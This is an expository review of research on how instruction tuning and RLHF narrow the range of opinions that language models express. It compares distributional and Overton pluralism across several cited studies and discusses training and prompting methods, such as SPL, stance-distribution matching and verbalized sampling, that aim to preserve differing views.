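An assistant that gives everyone the same reply can still show each user several views if the reply includes them. Tuned answers may vary less because each one includes views that a base model would spread over many answers, or because tuning has removed mistakes and stray text. To the extent that either is true, a fall in measured diversity overstates what users have lost.

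### Distributional and Overton pluralism

In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree. A model has steerable pluralism if users can shift its answers towards a given perspective, which is close to in-context steerability. It has distributional pluralism if, over many samples, it takes each position about as often as people in a given population do. It has Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable (the Overton window), if a single answer covers all the reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

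Suppose 45% of a town's residents favour compulsory voting as a civic duty, 30% oppose it as an attack on liberty, 15% oppose it because it brings in uninformed votes, and 10% would accept it if ballots offered "none of the above". Model A states one of these views in each answer, and each view appears in the same proportion as among residents. Model B always gives the same overview of all four views. Model C always gives the same overview of only the first two.

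| Model | Effective number of different answers | Views in one answer | Residents whose view appears in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 1 of 4 | 33% on average |
| B | 1 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| C | 1 | 2 of 4 | 75% |

Any measure of variety across samples ranks A first and scores B and C the same. But B is the most useful to someone who asks once, since even a user who asked A ten times would have a 35% chance of never seeing the fourth view. A researcher who wants to simulate the town needs A, because no resident answers with a survey of views, as B does. So whether tuning hurts the ordinary user depends on whether it turns a model like A into one like B or one like C.

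### What tuned answers keep

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. They sampled five answers to each of 434 disputed yes-or-no questions from the ConflictingQA set and to each of 50 open requests for information or advice.

On the disputed questions, the chat model's answers to the same question shared about twice as much vocabulary as the base model's did (0.36 compared with 0.17, where 1 means the same set of words). They also averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, so they had room for more views. GPT-4 labelled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both, and the chat model's five answers to each question usually had the same label. Lake and colleagues conclude that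 tuning reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. For the open requests, GPT-4 rated how much of a base answer's content a chat answer already contained, and separately how helpful the base answer was. The base answers with the most new information tended to be the least helpful. They infer that the chat model loses little high-quality information.

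This is good evidence that tuned answers combine material from several base answers, but weaker evidence that no views disappear. GPT-4 would probably give a low helpfulness score to three rough sentences defending an unusual position, and the test would then not count that position's disappearance as a loss. Rare views also had little chance of being sampled. A view that the base model expresses in 5% of its answers appears in only 23% of sets of five, and the low sampling temperature of 0.5 probably made such views rarer still.

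The stance labels have a different weakness, because "both" covers any answer that presents two sides. Models B and C would each get that label every time. Presenting both sides also may not improve the answer to a factual question, such as the one in the set about dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on English questions, and that their method can't detect views already missing from the base model.

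In a second experiment, they prompted the base model to imitate the chat model. With the best prompts, the closest of five base answers to an open request shared almost as many words with a chat answer as two chat answers shared with each other (0.33 compared with 0.34). However, those prompts included a summary of the answer to be imitated. The base model could evidently write such a survey, which fits the idea of latent convergence, but the summary had already supplied the views.

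### How many people's views one answer covers

To find out whether assistants behave like B or C, researchers need to know which views people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their 60 questions covered politics, religion, relationships and other matters of value. Each participant took three questions, and for each one:

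1. wrote a short answer giving their own view;
2. rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' answers represented that view;
3. voted on whether they agreed with at least ten other participants' answers.

The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". Coverage for a question is then

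coverage = viewpoints the answer covers / viewpoints people hold

and the Overton score is the average over questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

| Answers | Overton score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, in the weighted version) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
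| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models' answers combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On gun control, participants held six distinct viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33. Its weighted score was higher, at 0.66, because one of the two was the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants supported. The other seven models covered none of the six.

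By this measure, the models are closer to C than to B, but the unweighted scores make them look worse than they are. Each question had only about 60 respondents, and the grouping method produced as many as 19 viewpoints, so some viewpoints belong to only one or two people. On diversity programmes, for example, the only viewpoint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered had a weight of 1.7%, or about one respondent.

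The weighted scores avoid that problem but are still poor. Seven of the eight models scored below a hypothetical answer that represents only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups are noisier, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Some participants may also have felt only partly represented by an answer that gave equal space to views they reject. If so, the benchmark gives answers lower scores for being balanced.

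The last row is the most relevant to this question. Eight answers from eight models together covered 0.69 of the viewpoints, while the best single model covered 0.42. Part of the gain comes from having eight chances to pass a noisy threshold, but a gap this large suggests that different models leave out different views. A reader who consulted several assistants would therefore see more of the debate than one who relied on any single assistant.

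A bland centrist answer can seem unbiased to both parties but have low coverage because it represents few people's reasons. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with another study's ratings of political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage), but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

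Poole-Dayan and colleagues estimated scores for three newer models by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. The estimates were 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer models showed no general improvement. These estimates are rough. The same method overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, a large error given that the original eight models' scores on those questions span only 0.14.

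All of these models had been through post-training, so the benchmark can't show whether tuning removed the missing views. The chat model in Lake and colleagues' study may have combined most of the views its base model could produce and still left out much of what people think.

### Removed errors and remaining narrowing

The other reply, that tuning mostly removes errors, is easier to test on tasks with known solutions. On six such tasks with Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues compared how much embedding distance fell among all answers and among correct ones. For example, if distance fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers and 40% would come from removing varied mistakes.

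| Task | A correct answer | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | follows the prompt's format rules | 83.4% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | reaches the right result | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | passes the tests | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | passes the tests | under 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuning both removes errors and narrows the range of correct answers, in proportions that depend on the task. In program writing, most of the lost variety was in faulty code, but on IFEval most of it was among answers that passed. The IFEval result is the most relevant to opinions because its marking scheme checks only the form of an answer, so correct answers can differ freely in content.

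The HumanEval figure also depends on how one measures variety. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead of their embeddings, the Think model's programs looked fairly uniform, with a diversity of 0.53. They contrast this with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but the 0.89 comes from MBPP, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The variety that tuning removes from correct answers can be useful. Two of the Olmo models each solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt, but one model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 results raised that model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7.

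### Diversity weighted by quality

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine diversity and quality in one score, which they call effective semantic diversity. For two stories a and b, it is

d(a, b) = V(a) · V(b) · (1 − Sim(a, b))

where V is a story's quality and Sim is the similarity of the two stories' ideas, both on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the ratings. For programs, V is 1 if the code runs without errors, and two programs are equivalent if they give the same outputs on every test input.

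On 100 story prompts and 108 open-ended programming tasks, preference-tuned Llama models scored higher than SFT models, which scored higher than base models. This seems to contradict most research on diversity, but the scoring formula explains much of the result. For example, a base model whose stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.4 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.13. A tuned model whose stories have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 would score 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24, almost twice as high, although its stories are much more alike.

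Shypula and colleagues report that, without the quality weighting, the preference-tuned models' stories were clearly less varied than the SFT models'. Among the programs that ran, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models, but they wrote so many more working programs that they still had more distinct ones overall.

The combined score is the right measure for someone who wants 32 usable story ideas. It measures the range of views poorly, because better writing can raise it even when the number of positions falls.

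### Why opinions can't be filtered the same way

Opinions can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers have to filter them by some other standard, and the choice of standard can determine the result.

In the invented example at the start, the base model still has twice the tuned model's effective number of positions after its 18 unrelated replies are removed, so most of the lost range of views was not made up of errors. Suppose the filter also requires a reply to set out both sides. None of the base model's remaining 82 replies passes, because each one takes a position. With no acceptable replies left from the base model, tuning appears not to have reduced the range of views at all. A judge model that rates balanced answers as more helpful would have a similar but weaker effect.

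A better standard is whether people hold the view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, recommends checking a model's views against a set that people support, since a model can otherwise look more pluralistic by generating views that nobody holds. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark partly meets this standard because its viewpoints come from participants. But a view's popularity doesn't establish its merit, so a widespread misconception would count as a viewpoint, while a sound argument that no participant thought of would not.

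The large loss of diversity on contested values in Olmo 3, most of it at SFT, is also ambiguous. Sixteen nearly identical answers that each covered every view would lower the embedding distance about as much as 16 nearly identical arguments for one side. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that a model can appear collapsed and still preserve the stances that matter. Researchers could settle the question by listing the views in 16 answers from the base model to a PRISM prompt and checking how many of them appear in one answer from the tuned model. Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Lake and colleagues made that count on contested questions.

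### The same summary every time

An answer that covers both sides still involves choices about which arguments to include, which to put first and how to describe the disagreement. Dierking and colleagues note that a default perspective can appear in such framing, including in which views a model mentions. For example, an assistant might always present compulsory voting as a tradeoff between turnout and personal freedom. The stance label would be "both", even though the answer omits the views of people who refuse to vote on religious grounds or who think elections lend legitimacy to an unjust state.

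Such omissions matter more when they never vary. Suppose there are six reasonable views and every survey covers three of them. If the model always picks the same three, a hundred readers see only three views between them. If it picks three at random each time, a reader who asks twice sees 4.5 views on average, and a hundred readers almost certainly see all six. An Overton score computed for one answer at a time is 0.5 in both cases. Variety across samples therefore remains useful even when every answer is balanced, unless each answer already covers everything. (Objectives that set a target mix of views are a subject of the next section.)

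Lists of viewpoints also leave out much of what distinguishes one person's answer from another's. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs with individual human responses to find events, relationships and ways of expressing things that models don't produce. A summary can mention the burden of fines for not voting and still omit the account of a night-shift worker who missed the polls and couldn't pay.

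Balance may also depend on how the user asks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) broke people's free-form responses into claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Someone who mentions opposing compulsory voting may get a less complete range of views than someone who asks neutrally. Benchmarks that use only neutral questions would not detect this difference.

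## Training and prompting methods that preserve different views

Attempts to preserve a tuned model's range of views also test explanations for why that range narrows. If researchers change only one part of training and variety returns, that part probably contributed to the narrowing. The inference is weaker when the change would add variety whatever the cause, as raising the sampling temperature does.

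### A separate weight for variety

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into its two terms and gives the entropy term its own weight, written here as ω:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + ω · H(π) + λ · Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

When ω equals λ, this is the ordinary objective. In general the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(λ/ω) · exp(r(y)/ω)

and for two answers, where a share p of raters prefers A,

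tuned odds of A = (starting odds of A)^(λ/ω) × (p/(1−p))^(1/ω)

Training now raises the raters' odds to a power that depends on ω, so a developer can lower that power without keeping the model closer to its starting point. The table gives A's share of the tuned model's answers when 60% of raters prefer A and λ is 0.1.

| ω | Even starting odds | B nine times as common at the start |
|---|---|---|
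| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF or DPO) | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 71.7% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 54.6% |

At ω = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split when it starts out even and comes close when it starts out lopsided. In the lopsided case, ordinary RLHF with λ = 1 gives only 14%.

The ratio ω/λ works like a temperature applied to whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens each token choice separately, so errors become more likely as an answer gets longer. If the chance of a nonsense token at each step rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of 200-token answers without any nonsense falls from 82% to 13%. SPL's optimum preserves the order of whole answers from most to least probable.

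Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on a standard preference dataset with DPO and with a DPO-style version of SPL. They paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. SPL gave a better tradeoff than DPO at raised temperatures in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens. Quality still fell when ω was large.

The loss of accuracy is clearest in mathematics. With ω at 0.11, the SPL model solved 24% of easy school problems at the first attempt, compared with 34% for the DPO model. On hard problems both models nearly always failed at first, but after 128 attempts the SPL model had solved 58% and the DPO model 49%. The variety can therefore help someone who is able to check many attempts. However, DPO did better on the hard problems when both models used a rule that discards unlikely tokens. On factual multiple-choice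 questions, SPL lost little or no accuracy, and its models' probabilities matched their accuracy better than DPO's did.

The setting that helped with mathematics, ω = 0.11, would do little for a minority view, because the formula still gives a 60% majority 97.6% of the answers. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best between the ordinary setting and ω = 1, perhaps because of noise in the raters' choices.

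They tested opinions at ω = 0.2, sampling 32 answers to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass questionnaire. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). On the median statement, SPL's scores varied more than ordinary DPO's and about as much as DPO's at temperature 1.4, where many answers broke down into fragments of code and stray words. But the scale has no midpoint, so the judge had to score balanced answers as agreement or disagreement. For example, it scored an even-handed DPO answer about class and nationality as disagreement. Some of the measured variety may therefore come from the judge scoring neutral answers inconsistently. SPL's published answer to the same statement is readable, but it credits Frantz Fanon, with a page number, for a sentence that makes little sense.

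Raising only the entropy weight ω increased variety, so a small weight probably contributes to the narrowing. How much is less clear, because a larger ω also flattens any imbalance the starting model has from SFT. It would therefore add variety even if SFT had caused most of the narrowing.

### Cancelling the advantage of frequent answers

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to training reinforcing already common answers more strongly than rare ones. To correct this, they divide each answer's reward by its share of the current group of samples. Suppose six of eight samples argue for compulsory voting, two argue against it, and all earn a reward of 1. The rewards become 1.33 for each of the six and 4 for each of the two, so both positions receive a total of 8. In theory, training converges to a point where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward, so two equally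 rewarded answers end up equally common regardless of how common they were at the start.

One test used a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. A model trained with the ordinary algorithm went mostly to one region, although its objective included an entropy bonus. The corrected version reached all four, and the distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. These results support the paper's explanation for the grid, where the outcomes are few and easy to count.

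This is harder to do with text. If one good answer gets a reward of 1 and a thousand poor ones get 0.01 each, making probabilities proportional to reward gives the poor answers 91% of the probability. The same opinion can also be worded in countless ways. If all eight samples differ in wording, each has a share of one-eighth, so the correction scales every reward equally. To protect a minority position, a developer would first have to decide which answers express the same position.

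### A target mix of perspectives

Dierking and colleagues build that decision into the objective. The developer sorts answers into perspectives and chooses a target q, which states how often each perspective should appear. Let p be the model's actual mix. Training then maximises the ordinary objective J, on condition that KL(p ‖ q) stays below a chosen tolerance. A penalty with weight κ has the same effect:

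J(π) − κ · KL(p ‖ q)

Maximising J amounts to bringing π as close as possible to the ordinary optimum π*. For a perspective s, that distance splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(p ‖ p*) + Σ p(s) · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s))

The first part depends on how often each perspective appears, and p* is the mix under ordinary RLHF. The second depends on which answers the model gives within a perspective. The target restricts only the mix, so nothing prevents the second part from being zero, and at the optimum it is. The correction therefore multiplies the probability of every answer within a perspective by the same factor. It makes perspectives more or less common and leaves the distribution of answers within each one as RLHF would have it. The mix itself becomes a compromise:

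p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(λ/(λ+κ)) · q(s)^(κ/(λ+κ))

With the same 60% majority, λ = 0.1, and even starting and target shares, the penalty lowers A's share from 98.3% to 88.4% at κ = 0.1, 59.1% at κ = 1 and 51.0% at κ = 10.

Because the correction leaves each perspective as it was, the model argues each side as well as RLHF trained it to, but also as repetitively. If RLHF has reduced the case against compulsory voting to one paragraph about liberty, the correction makes that paragraph more common without adding a second argument.

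If κ is fixed, lowering λ can't eliminate a perspective that has a nonzero share of the target, but that perspective's share can still become very small. As λ approaches zero, the odds of the higher-reward perspective approach its target odds multiplied by exp(gap/κ), where the gap is the difference between the best rewards available to each perspective. At κ = 1 and with an evenly split target, the reward gap of a 60% majority gives a 60/40 split, but a gap of 5 leaves the lower-reward perspective with 0.7%.

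Dierking and colleagues' practical version, stance-distribution matching, departs from this theory. One judge model decides which prompts are relevant to a given dimension, such as individualism, and another rates where each answer falls between the dimension's two sides on a scale from 1 to 7. An answer gets a bonus when its rating is less common in recent samples than the target requires. The method pools ratings over all relevant prompts because a separate estimate for each prompt would take too many samples.

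Pooling weakens the guarantee considerably. Dierking and colleagues point out that a model can meet the pooled target while answering every question one-sidedly, as long as different questions favour different sides. They consider the pooled target more natural because deployed models receive many different prompts. But it is the wrong target for someone who wants a model to keep expressing both sides of the compulsory voting debate, because an assistant could score perfectly by always supporting compulsory voting and always taking the opposite side of the dimension on some other question.

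The paper reports two preliminary runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target for another, with λ = 0.01 and κ = 1.

| Rewarded side | Default answers on that side | Dimension with a target | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 43% → 97% | Hierarchy | 0.58 → 0.24 |
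| Indulgence | 82% → 91% | Individualism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

The reward remained effective while the mix of answers on the other dimension moved towards its target. On hierarchy, answers that had clustered on the egalitarian side spread to both sides. On individualism, most of the gain came from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. Dierking and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to a conflict between the objectives, because many questions about individualism also concern indulgence.

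The results show that a developer can optimise a reward and adjust a stance mix in the same training run. They give little evidence of the penalty's own effect, because the comparison is with the starting model, not a model trained on the same reward without the penalty. The same judge guided training and measured the outcome, and the runs did not test steerability.

### Who sets the target

In stance-distribution matching, the developer sets the target, and Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose it. Both targets they used gave neutral answers no weight, so a careful survey of both sides counted as a failure. That suits a simulation of people with firm opinions, but it is a strange aim for an assistant whose user asks once and might prefer to hear every view.

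SPL takes its target proportions from raters, who therefore set the target without being asked to. They judge which of two answers is better, and a supporter of compulsory voting may well prefer a well-written argument against it to a poor one in favour. The developer also chooses whom to hire as raters, and they may have little in common with the people who use the model.

Survey data would tie the target to what people believe, once the developer has chosen a population. Equal shares depend on how the developer counts views, even though they look more neutral. In the invented town of the previous section, 45% of residents opposed compulsory voting, each for one of two reasons. Equal shares for the town's four views would make half of the answers opposed, while equal shares for yes, no and a conditional yes would make a third opposed. Neither method suits questions of fact, because a popular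 misconception shouldn't get a share of the answers.

Outsiders can at least read an explicit target for the mix of views and object to it, which is much harder when the mix results from hiring decisions, a reward model and a value of λ.

### Several answers to one prompt

These objectives act after SFT, but much of the narrowing occurs during SFT. If SFT narrows a model partly because it sees only one answer per prompt, training it on several should help. Mai and Carson-Berndsen (2024) tested this on casual conversation in *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned one copy of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on 4,000 conversations with one reply each, and another on 1,000 conversations with four different replies each. GPT-4o wrote all the replies.

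At temperature 1, the mean embedding distance among five replies was 0.57 for the four-reply copy and 0.50 for the single-reply copy. The four-reply copy also produced more incoherent replies (4.0% compared with 2.6%). The extra variety was worth the added incoherence, because raising the single-reply copy's temperature to 1.25 produced less variety (a distance of 0.54) and more incoherent replies (4.5%). Both copies had the same teacher, so a developer can get some added variety by collecting several answers from one teacher instead of using more teachers.

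The full method also attaches a number to each reply. It uses an unlikelihood loss, which other researchers had used to discourage contradictions, to penalize the model for giving the same reply under a different number. At temperature 0.75, this raised the distance from 0.52 to 0.59 and the share of incoherent replies from 3.1% to 3.9%.

Survey data are an even more direct signal, since they give the share of people behind every answer. Jo's survey-trained Llama model moved closer to public opinion on new questions. Jo also trained copies on one topic at a time. In nearly every pairing of eight topics, training on one improved the match with public opinion on another, and training on politics notably helped with questions about trust in institutions.

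Despite these gains, the survey-trained model did worse on most of the subjects Jo plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suggests that training on answer letters confused the model about letters in general. Jo also asked the model for its thoughts on the death penalty and on universal healthcare, 100 times each, and saw no discernible difference from the untuned model. Jo read these answers for general trends and did not count the positions they took, but the result suggests that a model can learn how opinion divides among options A to D without changing the essays it writes.

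Training on short free answers changed the model's writing more and made it worse. Jo tuned another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to prompts such as "name something people read". This copy's answers matched the human ones better, but it cut off about a third of its short stories, wrote more often about a girl in a village, and told jokes without punchlines.

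*Spectrum Tuning* (2025), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, applies the idea more broadly. They assembled tasks for measuring and improving in-context steerability, coverage of the possible answers, and agreement with a target distribution. They report that tuning on these tasks improves these abilities and is, to their knowledge, the first method to improve agreement with target distributions over pretrained models. If this holds up, further training can extend a base model's range, and it narrows that range only when the data or objective calls for narrow answers. The survey experiments of Skobelev and colleagues support the same conclusion for multiple-choice opinions.

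### Asking for a list

Prompting methods don't change the model's weights, so they can only bring out variety that survived tuning. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling along with their account of typicality bias. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A program then picks one joke at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

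In verbalized sampling, asking for a list of answers seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. The table shows the percentage of possible answers covered after up to 50 responses.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 89% | 90% |
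| The same request, with probabilities | 90% | 84% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79% | 69% |

When Mai and Carson-Berndsen asked the original Mistral model for five different replies in one list, without probabilities, the embedding distance rose from 0.38 to 0.58, about as high as with their full training method. The share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3.6% to 7.9%, and the replies took 3.7 times as long. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, whereas separate samples keep producing the same most likely answer.

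This is good evidence that tuning suppresses many answers without erasing them. It doesn't show that typicality bias is the cause, because asking for a list would help no matter why one answer had become dominant. The evidence also comes from simple questions and small talk. Listing four positions on compulsory voting is easier than arguing each one well, and none of these comparisons tested how well models argue.

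The stated probabilities are also text that the model writes, so they can differ from how often it would give each answer. A model that nearly always surveys the debate when asked about compulsory voting might still assign 40% to support for it, as a guess about public opinion. Sampling from the list of answers would roughly simulate the public, but in an assistant it would make the stated view depend on chance, and users expect consistency. Showing the whole list avoids this and turns the reply into a survey of views.

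### Consistent personas that differ from one another

Mai and Carson-Berndsen also looked at the characters their models invented. In 300 conversations per model, the model played a character of its own choosing, and GPT-4o extracted the character's age group, gender, location, education and occupation. More than three-quarters of the original Mistral model's characters lived in the United States. Average entropy over the five attributes was 1.5 for the original model, 1.8 after training with one reply per conversation, 2.1 with four replies, and 2.5 with the full method.

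The characters clearly became more varied, but the scores probably overstate the change. The full method's entropy for gender was 1.9, but an even split between men and women gives only 1 bit, so other labels, perhaps including "unknown", must account for much of the spread. The test also didn't measure whether a character who began as a nurse in Lagos still had that identity ten turns later, or whether characters from different places held different opinions.

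None of the methods described here rewards both consistency within each persona and differences between personas. Abdulhai and colleagues' method rewards only consistency. A developer could combine their reward with stance-distribution matching by pooling stance ratings over personas instead of over prompts. If the target were an even split on compulsory voting, a hundred personas who all firmly opposed it would lose reward for missing the target, and personas who wavered would lose reward for contradicting themselves. Fifty firm supporters and fifty firm opponents would satisfy both terms.

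The target is necessary because a reward for difference alone would push personas to the ends of the scale, much as tuning on insecure code did. Even with a target, training could assign the right number of supporters to the wrong personas if their descriptions don't include voting. It could also match opinion on each issue separately but produce combinations of views that few real people hold. A fair test would compare the personas' answers across several issues with those of survey respondents who fit the same descriptions. It would also repeat each question often enough to distinguish a persona's settled view from random variation.
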